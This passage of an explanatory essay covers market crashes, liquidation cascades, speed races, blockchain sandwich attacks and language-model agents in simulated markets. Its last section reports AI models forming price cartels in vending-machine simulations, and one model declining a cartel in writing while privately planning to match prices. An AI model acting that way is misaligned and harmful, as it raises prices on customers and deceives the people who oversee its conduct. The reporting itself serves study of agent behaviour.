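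Sources also disagree about how the large order reached the market. Kirilenko and colleagues cite the market-data firm Nanex, which argues that the mutual fund company's program only posted offers for others to accept and never sold directly to waiting buyers. If so, other traders chose when to buy from the program, which makes it harder to blame for forcing the price down. But Kirilenko and colleagues also cite Menkveld and Yueshen, who had data on the order itself and found that about half of its sell orders were market orders, which execute immediately at whatever price is available. Menkveld and Yueshen add that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down during the crash, which would have left the futures market with fewer buyers.

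Five years later, American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of spoofing the E-mini, including on the day of the crash. False sell orders could have scared buyers away, but we can't tell whether they did from the trading records that Kirilenko and colleagues used, because those records contain only completed trades.

Whether an exploitative strategy was at work therefore depends on the participant. The mutual fund company was protecting its own shares with a badly designed but ordinary program, and it gained nothing from the crash. Trading just ahead of price changes may well be exploitative, but the fast traders did it every day, usually without a crash. Spoofing is clearly exploitative, but how much it added to this fall is unknown.

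### October 2025: when the exchange does the selling

In cryptocurrency markets, the exchange often does the forced selling. The most popular contracts are perpetual futures, which follow the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. A trader can put up $1,000 and hold a contract on $10,000 of bitcoin. A fall of roughly 10% then wipes out the whole $1,000 (*Autodeleveraging*, 2025). To avoid covering losses beyond the trader's $1,000, the exchange automatically sells the position before the price falls that far, which is called liquidation.

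In a fast fall, the exchange may not find buyers for a trader's position at a price that covers the losses. A backstop run by the exchange can then take over the position. If this isn't enough, the exchange closes the positions of traders who are profiting from bets on the fall, which limits the profit it has to pay them. This is called auto-deleveraging. According to *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026), Binance, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, ranks traders by their profit and how much they have borrowed to decide whose positions to close first.

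Cryptocurrency prices fell steeply on 10 October 2025 after sudden news about tariffs, setting off the largest wave of liquidations on record. The best data come from Hyperliquid, an exchange that records its trades and positions on a public blockchain. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) cites $2.1 billion of liquidations there within 12 minutes, which left a shortfall of $304.5 million. To cover it, the exchange took $704.6 million from winning traders, more than twice what it needed. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) estimates that Hyperliquid closed about $2.05 billion of winning traders' positions in this way that day, mostly between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC.

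Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, calculated a g of only about 0.1 to 0.2 from Hyperliquid's records, although the size of the crash suggests a value close to 1. The calculation multiplies the value of positions that a given fall would liquidate by the price impact of each dollar sold. With g in this range, forced selling would turn an initial fall of 10% into one of 11% to 12.5%.

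The low figure is surprising because price impact during the cascade averaged between three and nine times its usual level for the six main contracts on Hyperliquid. Garcia Seuma attributes the low figure to the exchange's backstop, which directly took over the positions behind 63% of the forced selling. Those sales never reached the order book, so they didn't push the price down and couldn't trigger further liquidations. The selling was also over quickly, with 88% of it in the first half-hour.

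Garcia Seuma attributes the depth of such crashes to the size of the first shock, the number of positions in its path and the loss of liquidity. A crash can therefore be severe even if g stays far below 1. The measure also gave little warning in advance. Of seven large cascades since 2022, only four were preceded by a higher g than was typical in similar price falls that did not become cascades.

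However, the estimate covers only feedback within a single exchange. Forced sales on Hyperliquid could lower the price on Binance and trigger liquidations there, which would push the price down on Hyperliquid again. Part of what looks like an outside shock on one exchange may therefore be feedback from another, and g for the whole market could be well above 0.2. Outsiders lack the data to check this. Binance has stopped publishing detailed records of individual liquidations, according to the companion study *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), and outsiders can't fully audit whose positions it closed.

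Most of the traders whose positions were liquidated had used a common strategy of betting on rising prices with borrowed money. The exchange's rules made the selling automatic, but they were public and applied to everyone. Auto-deleveraging did move money from winning traders to cover other people's losses, and someone who had bet on a fall to protect a holding of bitcoin could lose that protection during a crash.

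Hyperliquid's open positions are public, so a large trader could exploit others by working out which price would trigger many liquidations, pushing the price down to it and buying back cheaply from the forced sellers. A learning agent rewarded for profit might find this strategy the way Byrd's agent found spoofing. The research on 10 October doesn't establish whether anyone did this. The public records list accounts and trades, but not the owners' identities or intentions.

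### Language models that sell on falling prices

Language-model agents could become another source of automated selling. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) asked three language models what they would do with a shareholding in various situations, then added agents that made the same decisions to a simulated market. Without these agents, prices fell 9.2% in a crash modelled on the one in 2010. With 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell, the drop was 17.3%, though no trader in the simulation was trying to cause a crash. If feedback from the agents caused all of the additional fall, their g was about 1 − 9.2/17.3, or 0.47.

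All three models sold their entire holding after reading a single fake headline, even without a falling price. They did the same with a hoax from 2000, a false press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes. With 400 agents in the market, the fake headline caused a crash in every run because each agent sold everything and all their orders arrived at almost the same time.

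In this case, the exploitative strategy belongs to someone who sells the share short, then plants the headline and profits from misleading others. The agents' owners only use a common rule, and they lose money by it. The number 400 is a poor guide to real markets, since the effect depends on how much money each agent controls compared with the buy orders available.

### More volatility without more harm

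A learning agent can strengthen the feedback loop and still leave other investors better off on average. Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025), in *Trading against Algorithms*, show this in a mathematical model of a market where fully rational, risk-averse investors trade with a large Q-learning agent. The agent estimates how much more it will earn from buying the share than from selling it. This estimate is a single number, Q, and the agent buys more as Q rises.

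After each period, Q changes by

2αR − αQ

where R is the return on the share and α is again the learning rate. The factor of 2 is there because a gain for buyers is an equal loss for sellers, so the agent raises its estimate for buying and lowers its estimate for selling by the same amount. Good news about the company raises the price and therefore Q. The agent then buys more, which raises the price again. If the price goes up by Π′ dollars for each unit that Q rises, the volatility of the share is

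(volatility without the agent)/(1 − 2αΠ′)

This is the same formula as s/(1 − g), with g equal to 2αΠ′. For example, a learning rate of 0.1 and a Π′ of 2.5 give a g of 0.5 and double the volatility. The effect is strongest when Q is near zero, because a small price change is then enough to switch the agent between buying and selling. When Q is very high or very low, the agent keeps trading in the same direction, and volatility stays close to normal.

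If the investors trade only to make money, they always gain from the agent's presence, because they understand how it behaves and can profit from its mistakes. But they may also trade to protect themselves against other risks. In Banerjee and Szydlowski's main example, 75% of the investors have other income that rises and falls with the company's fortunes, so they want to sell the share. The remaining 25% have the opposite risk and want to buy. Because more investors want to sell than buy, the price is low.

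The agent learns that buying at this low price is profitable. Its purchases raise the price, which helps the many investors who want to sell and hurts the few who want to buy. The agent can make a profit while the average investor also gains, so P and E can both be positive even though some people lose. In the example, a larger agent increases both volatility and investors' average gain. A regulator who judged the agent by volatility alone would therefore misjudge its effect on the average investor.

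The result depends on the two groups' trading needs. When these roughly cancel out, there is little demand for the agent's service, and it loses money to the other investors. The investors are also unusually well informed. They can work out the agent's learning rate from prices almost immediately, and part of their gain comes from trading against the agent, so real investors would probably gain less. The model does not cover a crash, because it has no loss limits or forced sales and its equilibrium exists only when 2αΠ′ is below 1.

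## Races for speed and transaction order, and market designs that remove the prize

Some exploitative strategies add a little to the cost of every trade and can go on for years without ever causing a crash. In stock markets, trading firms race to trade at prices that public news has just made out of date. On blockchains, bots pay to have their transactions placed just before or after someone else's. Economists and engineers have tried to stop both practices by changing market rules to remove the profit.

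### One race, from the news to the trade

A market maker on an exchange near New York might offer to buy 1,000 shares of an S&P 500 index fund at $99.99 and to sell 1,000 at $100.01. If the price of S&P 500 futures then jumps in Chicago, everyone watching knows that the fund's shares are now worth, say, $100.10, so the offer to sell at $100.01 is out of date.

Five trading firms, including the market maker, see the jump at the same instant and have equally fast equipment. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, while the other four send orders to buy at $100.01. The exchange handles messages one at a time, and tiny random delays determine which comes first. The market maker has one chance in five of cancelling in time. Otherwise, one of its rivals buys 1,000 shares for 9 cents less than each is worth and makes $90, a practice known as latency arbitrage, which traders also call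 sniping.

The market maker has to recover these losses from its customers. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, model a market in which nobody has private information and holding shares carries no risk, so that competition should shrink the gap between buying and selling prices to nothing. It doesn't, because of sniping. If h is half the gap and each piece of news moves the share's value by J, the gap settles where

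(investors' trades per minute) × h = (news jumps per minute) × (J − h)

With nine investor trades and one 10-cent jump a minute, 9h = 10 − h, so h is 1 cent. The left side is what the market maker earns from investors, and the right side is the full value of the race. The market maker has to earn that much from investors because it loses the race to its rivals four times in five and gives up the one-in-five chance it would have had as a racer.

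Real firms spend money to be faster than their rivals. *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) describes a $300 million cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13 in 2010 and was soon obsolete. In the paper's model, firms enter the race until their total spending on speed equals the profit from being fastest, and investors end up paying for that spending.

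In the earlier examples, competition reduced the profit on the underpriced share. In a speed race, the news determines the size of the mispricing, and a faster firm only changes who collects it. Budish and colleagues' data for the S&P 500 future and a fund tracking the index are consistent with this. The median opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but profitability stayed constant, according to a Richmond Fed summary of the research. Budish and colleagues estimated that arbitrage between these two instruments alone was worth about $75 million a year.

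### What the races cost investors

Ordinary market data leave out the losers of a race, because a failed order never changes the order book. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses the London Stock Exchange's complete message records for about 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. These 2.2 billion messages include failed attempts to trade or cancel. The paper counts a race when several traders tried to trade or cancel at the same price at almost the same moment and at least one failed.

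The average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the message that arrived second won because of random delays inside the exchange. Races accounted for 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of them. The average prize was about £2, and roughly a fifth of races were unprofitable one second later.

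Aquilina and colleagues estimate the cost of the races at 0.0053% of trading outside them, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade, and say that ordinary households need not worry about it. But investors in these shares paid only about 0.03% for liquidity, so eliminating the races would cut that cost by 17%. Worldwide, the researchers put the prize at around $5 billion a year in shares alone, ranging from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how much time they allowed for a race.

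The counts and winning margins are reliable, at least for London in 2015. The 17% figure is a theoretical prediction, and the $5 billion figure comes from applying a ratio from one country's market to the rest of the world. Budish is the best-known advocate of the reform that these figures support.

Acting against individual firms would achieve little, because the harm comes from the way the exchange processes orders. If a regulator banned one of the five firms in the example, the chance that somebody hits the outdated offer would fall only from 80% to 75%. The winner takes £2 from the market maker, but if the winner had stayed out, another racer would probably have taken it.

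### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, without showing them to anyone. It then matches them all together at a single price.

Suppose the futures price jumps so late in the interval that the market maker can't cancel its offer to sell 1,000 shares at $100.01. The other four firms all want the shares, but arriving first no longer helps, because a bid of $100.01 loses to one of $100.02, which loses to one of $100.03, and so on. If all four end up bidding $100.09 for 1,000 shares each, the auction price is $100.09 and each firm gets 250 shares. The market maker loses $10 instead of $90, and each of the others makes $2.50. If two of the firms had bid $100.10, the market maker would have lost nothing.

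The market maker would usually cancel before the batch ends. If each batch lasts 100 milliseconds and the fastest firm is 0.1 milliseconds ahead, its advantage matters only for news that arrives in one particular thousandth of the interval.

The exchange can apply the same rule to everyone without working out who is sniping or what they intended, whereas to enforce a ban on spoofing it would have to work out who was spoofing and why. The rule can work even on a learning agent that nobody fully understands, because being first would earn the agent almost nothing.

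*Discrete or continuous trading?* challenges this theory, arguing that batch auctions can make liquidity worse unless they are very frequent or very rare. Fast firms post more offers in an auction market, and some of these go out of date before the firms have processed the latest news. Rivals who have already processed it then profit at their expense. Competition between these rivals has the opposite effect on liquidity, so the net effect depends on how often auctions take place.

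*Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (2020) identifies a danger in very short intervals. If only one fast firm reaches an auction, it can bid $100.01 without competition and keep the whole 9 cents. Longer intervals bring in more bidders. Even so, fast traders in this model profit less from information under batches than under continuous trading. The two papers suggest that the length of the interval matters more than the principle of batching, but both rely on models. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Its experience shows that a large exchange can run on batches, but it doesn't show what would happen with intervals of a tenth of a second.

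Exchanges also have a financial reason not to switch to batches. Budish reports that American stock exchanges earn more than $1 billion a year from selling fast connections and data, while competition has reduced their trading fees to about a hundredth of a cent per share. In Budish's model with Lee and Shim, the first exchange to adopt batches would attract customers and make money, but other exchanges would copy it, and then all of them would lose their income from speed. Each exchange can therefore be better off keeping the present system as long as the others do, much like the two traders who each held back to 600 shares. Private innovation had not solved the problem by 2023, and Budish thinks a regulator might have to push a first exchange to switch.

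### Speed bumps, message charges and quote stuffing

A speed bump is a smaller change. The exchange delays orders to buy or sell but lets cancellations through immediately, which gives the market maker a head start. A delay of one millisecond is at least a hundred times the usual winning margin in London. Delaying every message equally would postpone the race. The American exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, but its own computer can reprice certain orders without the delay, which protects them from sniping.

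The head start also lets market makers back out of ordinary trades. When a pension fund buys on one exchange, the offers on another might disappear before its order gets through the speed bump. Snipers can also still go after outdated prices on the many exchanges without speed bumps, since American shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues. At least five exchanges proposed speed bumps between 2015 and 2019, but Aquilina and colleagues found no broad consensus among regulators about whether to intervene.

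Exchanges can also charge firms that send too many messages for each trade they complete. These charges do little to stop sniping, because a racer sends only one or two messages. With a £2 prize and a one-in-five chance of winning, an order is worth 40 pence on average, so the charge would have to exceed 40 pence per message to deter racers. A market maker that updated its prices 10,000 times a day would then pay over £4,000 a day, and would pass the cost on to investors. A small charge per message also failed to stop Byrd's simulated agent from spoofing.

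Message charges make more sense against quote stuffing, the practice of flooding an exchange with orders and cancellations to slow everyone else down. Suppose an exchange takes 10 microseconds to process each message. A burst of 5,000 messages then holds up everyone behind it for 50 milliseconds, thousands of times longer than the usual winning margin. The burst also slows rivals as they read the shared data feed, where the exchange reports each change to the order book. The sender can ignore its own orders, but rivals have to read them all before they know the current price. At a penny per message, the burst would cost £50, far more than the average race is worth.

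Budish says that exchange computers fell behind during the flash crash of 6 May 2010 and again on 15 October 2014, when the price of US government bonds moved violently. These backlogs weren't necessarily deliberate, since a sudden rush of ordinary orders can also cause them. Trading in batches would help whether or not a backlog was deliberate, because it would give the exchange a fixed period to process each group of orders.

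### Trading around someone else's transaction

On a blockchain such as Ethereum, a transaction normally waits in a public queue, the mempool, until someone adds it to the next block. On Ethereum, miners did this until 2022, and participants called validators have done it since. Whoever assembles the block chooses which transactions to include and in what order. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "miner extractable value" for the profit available from this power. People now usually call it maximal extractable value, or MEV, because Ethereum no longer has miners.

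Much of it comes from automated exchanges. These use a smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain) instead of an order book. The contract holds a pool of two currencies and trades with anyone. A common rule keeps the product of the two balances constant. If a pool holds $1,000,000 and 100,000 tokens, the product is 100 billion and the price is about $10 per token. If someone pays in $10,000, the dollar balance rises to $1,010,000, so the token balance must fall to 99,009.9 and the buyer receives the other 990.1 tokens (ignoring fees).

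A purchase is visible in the mempool before it happens, so a bot can buy just before it and sell just after. Traders call this a sandwich attack.

| Transaction | Dollars in pool | Tokens in pool | Trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | – |
| Bot pays $10,000 | 1,010,000 | 99,009.9 | 990.1 tokens |
| User pays $10,000 | 1,020,000 | 98,039.2 | 970.7 tokens |
| Bot sells its 990.1 tokens | 1,009,802 | 99,029.3 | $10,198 |

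The bot makes $198. The user gets 19.4 fewer tokens, a loss of about $194. The remaining $4 comes from whoever next brings the pool's price back into line with other markets. A typical pool fee of 0.3% on each of the bot's trades would reduce its profit by about $60.

Users can limit the damage by setting a minimum number of tokens they will accept. A user who accepts up to 2% fewer tokens than expected would still be exposed to this attack. With a limit of 0.5%, the bot could spend only about $2,500 before the user's purchase failed, and its profit before fees would fall to about $50. But a tight limit makes the purchase fail more often when the price moves for ordinary reasons. Algithami (2026) warns in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* that AI agents face the same risk whenever they send transactions through a public mempool.

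Not all MEV is exploitative. Some bots close price gaps between pools, as the trader with two stock exchanges did. These bots do harm mainly through how they compete to trade first.

### Bidding wars

In the years Daian and colleagues studied, bots competed by offering miners higher fees. One contest in November 2018 began when somebody offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, apparently because of a typing error. Two bots competed to buy the token more cheaply and sell it to this person for a gain of about $267. They made 85 bids in less than 14 seconds, but the contest was over after about five seconds and the later bids had no effect. The winner paid a fee of about $5. The loser paid about $1.50 even though its transaction failed, because a failed transaction still takes up space in the block.

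A $5 fee for a $267 prize suggests that the bots weren't competing very hard. Across almost 139,000 such trades, the winning bot typically kept 65% of the revenue. Over time, most bots came to raise their bids by only 15% or by 12.5%, the smallest increase a popular version of the Ethereum software accepted. Daian and colleagues show that two bots can sustain slow bidding if each responds to a larger or earlier raise by immediately bidding away the whole profit. This resembles the punishments in Dou and colleagues' quiet markets, but with real money. The small raises are only weak evidence of collusion, though, because a bot that wanted to win cheaply might also raise by the minimum.

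Large prizes can even threaten the blockchain's records, because a miner who could rewrite past blocks could take the profits others made in them. In one block, a bot made 101.6 ether, Ethereum's currency, from an error in an exchange's pricing formula, while the miner's standard reward was 3 ether. Daian and colleagues give the example of a token that rises from $1 to $3 in a day when people trade $1 million of it. By rewriting that day, an attacker could take the buyer's side of every trade and gain $2 million. Renting enough computing power to do so would have cost about $1.78 million in March 2019. Ethereum has since replaced mining, so that price no longer applies.

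Agents can also profit directly from programming errors like this one. Anthropic reported in 2025 that AI agents had found smart-contract flaws worth a combined $4.6 million.

The organisation Flashbots moved the bidding off the blockchain. Its software let bots send miners sealed bids for a particular transaction order, and losing bids never reached a block. According to a newsletter by JonahB, Maddiaa0 and NFTtaylor, miners with most of Ethereum's mining power were using the software by early 2021. The public bidding wars largely ended, fees fell for ordinary users and miners earned more. A successor, MEV-Boost, runs similar auctions for the right to build whole blocks.

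These auctions removed the waste but did not stop sandwich attacks. If several bots spot the same $10,000 purchase and compete for the $198, a bot that can't see its rivals' offers might pay the miner $190 to be sure of winning. The user is still short 19.4 tokens, and most of the money now goes to whoever controls the order of transactions.

### Hiding transactions, and what the bots did next

A more direct way to prevent sandwich attacks is to hide transactions in a private mempool until they are in a block. This seems to work well on rollups, which are cheaper networks that process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that sandwich attacks were rare on rollups with private mempools. Most of the apparent attacks were false alarms, and the median attack lost money.

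On Ethereum itself, users can send transactions through private channels, but this doesn't fully protect them. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) identified 2,932 attacks on such transactions in November and December 2024. The victims lost about $409,000, or $131 per transaction, and one address suffered 28 attacks. *No Place to Hide* (2026) found that the daily number of public sandwich attacks had fallen, but that bots were attacking protected transactions too. These attacks are riskier because the bot can't predict exactly where in the block the victim's transaction will land. Still, 91.9% of them made money, compared with 98.9% of public attacks.

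Private mempools stop bots from seeing the price gaps that other people's trades are about to create, but the gaps still appear, and the first bot to reach one still profits. As a side effect, bots guess by sending a stream of transactions that check prices in dozens of pools, trade if there is a profit and otherwise do nothing.

Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* measured the result in 2025. One bot on Base, a large rollup, made about 350 failed attempts for every successful trade. The successful trade that Flashbots examined earned 12 cents. Counting the failures, each success used about 132 million units of gas, a measure of the computing a transaction needs. A bot that knew where the gap was could have made the same trade with about 200,000.

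Between November 2024 and February 2025, Base increased its capacity from 15 million to 26 million units of gas per second. Almost all of the increase went to bots, whose share rose from a fifth to more than half, while the amount left for everyone else stayed at around 12 million. The bots paid only about 14% of the fees on Base in February, and two operators were responsible for more than 80% of the spam.

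Extra capacity didn't help because lower fees make more attempts worthwhile. A bot that earns 12 cents from one attempt in 350 breaks even if each attempt costs about 0.034 cents. If new capacity halves the fee, the bot can afford 700 attempts, and opportunities that were once too small or unlikely become worth pursuing. Each bot pays only its own fees, while the congestion it causes burdens other users and everyone who runs a computer that has to process the failed attempts.

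Flashbots designs auctions for MEV, so it has an interest in describing the problem as serious, but other researchers have also found a lot of spam. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* estimates that this kind of arbitrage used 51% of gas on Base and 55% on Optimism in early 2025, but only 7% on Arbitrum. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure* puts spam at about a quarter of gas on both Base and Arbitrum over all of 2025. The estimates cover different periods and probably use different definitions of spam. Flashbots itself found that other users' share of Base's capacity began to recover after February, as trading in joke cryptocurrencies declined.

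Hiding transactions on the rollups thus removed the profit from sandwiching users but left the profit from closing price gaps, and made the competition for it more wasteful. A speed bump on a single stock exchange has a similar weakness, because traders can still profit from outdated prices elsewhere. Before changing a rule, a market's designer needs to ask how else the same bots could use their skills to profit.

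Flashbots proposes to deal with both prizes together. Bots would run inside secure hardware, where they could see pending transactions but could only place their own trades after a user's. They would bid openly for that position instead of flooding the network with speculative transactions. A similar system had been running on Ethereum for several months when Flashbots published its findings. Users would have to trust the hardware, and an auction takes time to run, which limits how quickly the network can produce blocks. Whoever receives the money from the winning bids would also have a reason to perpetuate the price gaps.

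## What language-model agents do when they run shops and marketplaces

Unlike the arbitrage bots on Base, which only have to reach a price gap first, a language-model agent can run a whole shop. It can order stock, set prices, describe the products and answer emails from customers and rivals. Researchers have tested such agents in simulated markets, and the results seem to conflict. Most of the shops in one study undercut each other until they went bankrupt, while those in another formed cartels to keep prices high.

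### A price war between five shops

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, set up five shops that sell the same product for 365 simulated days. Each day, a language model decides how much stock its shop buys and what price it charges. The model sees the shop's results for the last three days and some of its rivals' latest prices, but it can't send the rivals messages. About 30 buyers arrive each day. They are simple programs that look at a few shops chosen at random and buy from the cheapest. A shop's daily profit is

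ps − cb − f − τC

where p is its price, s the number of units it sells, c the cost of a unit ($1.00), b the number of units it buys, f a daily overhead of $2, C its cash and τ a 5% tax on that cash. Each shop starts with $500 and closes for good when its cash falls below zero.

A shop can therefore fail without selling below cost. If the 30 buyers take one unit each and are split evenly among the shops, each shop sells six units a day and must charge at least $1.33 to cover its overhead. A shop that sells nothing runs out of cash after 51 days, mainly because of the tax.

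How evenly the buyers split depends on how many shops each buyer compares. If all five prices differ and no shop runs out of stock, the average number of customers per day is as follows.

| Shop | Buyers see 1 shop | Buyers compare 3 | Buyers compare 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| Second cheapest | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Third | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Fourth | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Most expensive | 6 | 0 | 0 |

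When buyers compared three shops, 87% of the shops run by Google's Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, as did 67% of those run by OpenAI's GPT 5.4. None of those run by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. The Gemini shops cut their prices below cost until most of the shops had closed, and the survivors then charged an average of $3.42. Prices ended at $3.69 in the GPT shops and settled at $1.94 in the Sonnet shops.

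These percentages come from three runs per model, with 15 shops in total for each model, so 87% means 13 shops and 67% means ten. Shops in the same run aren't independent, because a shop that starts a price war draws the others into it. The difference between Gemini and Sonnet is probably real, because every Gemini run lost at least three shops and no Sonnet run lost any. The difference between Gemini and GPT could easily be due to chance.

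Collapse was more likely when buyers compared more shops. This follows from the table, though Karten and colleagues call it counterintuitive. When buyers compare all five shops, a shop can lose every customer by pricing one cent too high.

*Agent Bazaar* misleadingly describes the collapse as the language-model version of the 2010 flash crash. In the flash crash, buyers withdrew and prices soon recovered, whereas buyers keep coming to the simulated shops every day. The sellers choose to cut their prices to win customers, and prices end up higher than they would have been without the price war.

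### Who gains when prices fall below cost

Buyers gain from the price war at first. Suppose it holds the price at $0.80 for 50 days, and the single surviving shop then charges $3.42 for the rest of the year. Relative to the Sonnet shops' price of $1.94, 30 buyers a day would save a total of $1,710 during the war and pay an extra $13,986 afterwards. They would save money over the year only if the war lasted more than 206 days. The owners of the four failed shops lose $500 each, partly to the buyers who got cheap goods and partly to overhead and tax.

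A shop that sells below cost loses money during the price war, so P is negative and undercutting isn't an exploitative niche. It becomes one if the survivor's later profits exceed its early losses, because everyone else is then worse off over the year. Competition lawyers call this predatory pricing when a firm does it on purpose. The study doesn't establish that any model planned it, and the survivor may just have noticed that its rivals were gone.

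The high price also depends on the simulation's rule that nobody can open a new shop. On a real marketplace, a product that costs $1.00 and sells for $3.42 would quickly attract new sellers, unless they expected the survivor to start another price war.

### Telling agents to hold their prices

Karten and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a "stabilizing firm", a shop whose model is instructed never to sell below cost, including overhead, and not to follow rivals who do. The model also reviews the shop's best days so far before each decision.

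When buyers saw only one shop each, having three stabilizing firms out of five cut bankruptcies to between 13% and 20%. When buyers compared three shops, more than 80% of the Gemini and GPT shops still failed with three stabilizing firms, which for GPT was worse than with none. With five stabilizing firms, the Gemini rate fell to 7%. When buyers compared all five shops, more than 65% failed with every model, even though all five were stabilizing firms. The stabilizing instruction keeps a shop from selling at a loss but doesn't bring it customers, and a shop without customers still has to pay overhead and tax.

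As a second remedy, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, rewarding it for the outcomes of whole simulated markets. They started with all five shops as stabilizing firms and reduced the number of stabilizing firms as the model improved. During training, the share of shops that survived rose from 21% to 87%, and the price settled near $2.00. The survival rate of untrained competitors in the same market also rose, from zero to 68%, presumably because a shop that can sell at $1.90 has less reason to go below $1.00.

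This is the study's most encouraging result, but the test was easier than the original one. Training runs lasted 32 days instead of 365, and in that time a shop with $500 could sell nothing and still be open at the end. The competitors were also copies of the original model that couldn't learn. A rival that could learn would soon discover that the trained shop holds its price near $2.00 and that charging $1.99 draws away many of that shop's customers. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the model against agents that keep adapting.

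They also combine their results into an Economic Alignment Score, the average of four parts:

- stability, which is (1 − bankruptcy rate) × (1 − price volatility)
- integrity, which is the rate of detecting fraudulent sellers × (1 − the rate of buying from them)
- welfare, which is the share of the market that survives
- profit

The trained model scored 0.79, the highest of 20 models. Its untrained version scored 0.47, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT 5.4 scored 0.38. Size made little difference among the others, as two 405-billion-parameter models scored 0.72 and 0.18. Some of the trained model's lead is unsurprising, because its training rewarded much of what the score measures.

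A bigger problem is that no part of the score depends on what buyers pay in the shop market. Five shops that all charged $3.42 every day and stayed in business would do very well on stability, welfare and profit, so the score can't distinguish a healthy market from a cartel. The stabilizing firm's instructions don't make that distinction either. If five real competitors all ordered their agents not to follow price cuts, using the same instructions, a competition authority would have reason to investigate where the orders came from.

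### One seller behind many names

The second market in *Agent Bazaar* is for used cars. Twelve sellers offer cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds, and language models act for both sides. A buyer sees up to five listings, each with a price, a description and the seller's reputation, but learns a car's true condition only after paying for it. One dishonest seller controls three, six or nine of the twelve seller accounts. Computer scientists call such accounts, which look independent but belong to one party, Sybil identities. Each has its own writing style, and all of them advertise cars in poor condition as being in better condition.

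Buyers vote on the seller after each purchase, and an account's reputation is the share of upvotes among its last ten votes. A new account starts at 0.8. When a dishonest account falls below 0.3, its owner closes it and opens another at 0.8. If the starting score stands for eight upvotes out of ten, and each cheated buyer's downvote replaces an upvote, the account can cheat six buyers before its owner drops it. A poor car is worth $5,000 in this market, so six buyers who each pay $30,000 for one lose $150,000 in total.

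Fraud made up less than 5% of sales revenue with three dishonest accounts and 10% to 17% with nine, depending on the buyers' model. The share was lowest when Gemini did the buying. Nine accounts are 75% of the sellers, so the buyers avoided most of the fraud. They still lost money because each mistake cost much more than a good purchase gained. A buyer who pays $45,000 for a car worth $50,000 gains $5,000, so it takes five such purchases to make up for one $25,000 loss.

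Buyers also traded less, with offers per round falling from about ten when three accounts were dishonest to six when nine were. Karten and colleagues attribute this to caution, though part of the drop must come from the number of honest sellers falling from nine to three. Honest sellers kept near-perfect reputations, while the dishonest accounts sank to between 0.4 and 0.5. Buyers could therefore have avoided nearly all the fraud by refusing sellers rated below 0.9, but that rule would also shut out every honest newcomer, who starts at 0.8 just as a swindler does. Marketplaces can reduce this harm to newcomers by making new identities harder to obtain.

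The prompt-based remedy here is a "skeptical guardian", a buyer whose instructions list the usual price range for each condition and warn that some sellers lie. With six dishonest accounts and Gemini as the buyer, the guardian cut the fraudulent share of revenue by about 30%, and buyers as a group went from heavy losses to roughly breaking even. Breaking even is a poor result for car buyers, and the guardian still bought some bad cars.

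Training only slightly improved the 9-billion-parameter model's detection of dishonest listings, from 88% to 92%. Even maintaining the detection rate was an achievement, because the number of dishonest accounts grew from three to about seven during training. The model's rate of buying from dishonest sellers was 11%, but it also bought from honest sellers only 17% to 33% of the time.

The experiment tests whether buyers can recognise this fraud. It doesn't show that an agent would invent it, because the researchers gave the dishonest seller its accounts, its goods and the rule for replacing a damaged reputation.

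### Vending machines and price cartels

The startup Andon Labs tests whether language models can run a business over a long period. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is its bank balance at the end. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They start with $500 and can email each other, trade goods and send money. Andon Labs reads their emails and reasoning afterwards, so it can see agreements that would not show up in price data.

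In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed fixed prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and all three of its rivals accepted, according to Claude World. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that when a rival ran out of Kit Kats, Opus raised its own price for them by 75%. The price increase is less objectionable than the agreement, because raising the price of a scarce product is ordinary shopkeeping, while price agreements between competitors are illegal in most countries.

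Later models varied in how often they joined cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often and earned less than its predecessors. The next month, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that cartel behaviour had returned with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. In one game, Fable 5 planned to become a rival's wholesale supplier so that it could dictate the rival's prices.

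In another case, Fable 5 declined in writing to join a cartel but privately planned to match its competitors' prices, according to NeuronFeed. Customers would pay much the same as if it had joined, but the written record would show a refusal. That makes this kind of collusion harder to prosecute than the earlier agreements, which the models spelled out in emails.

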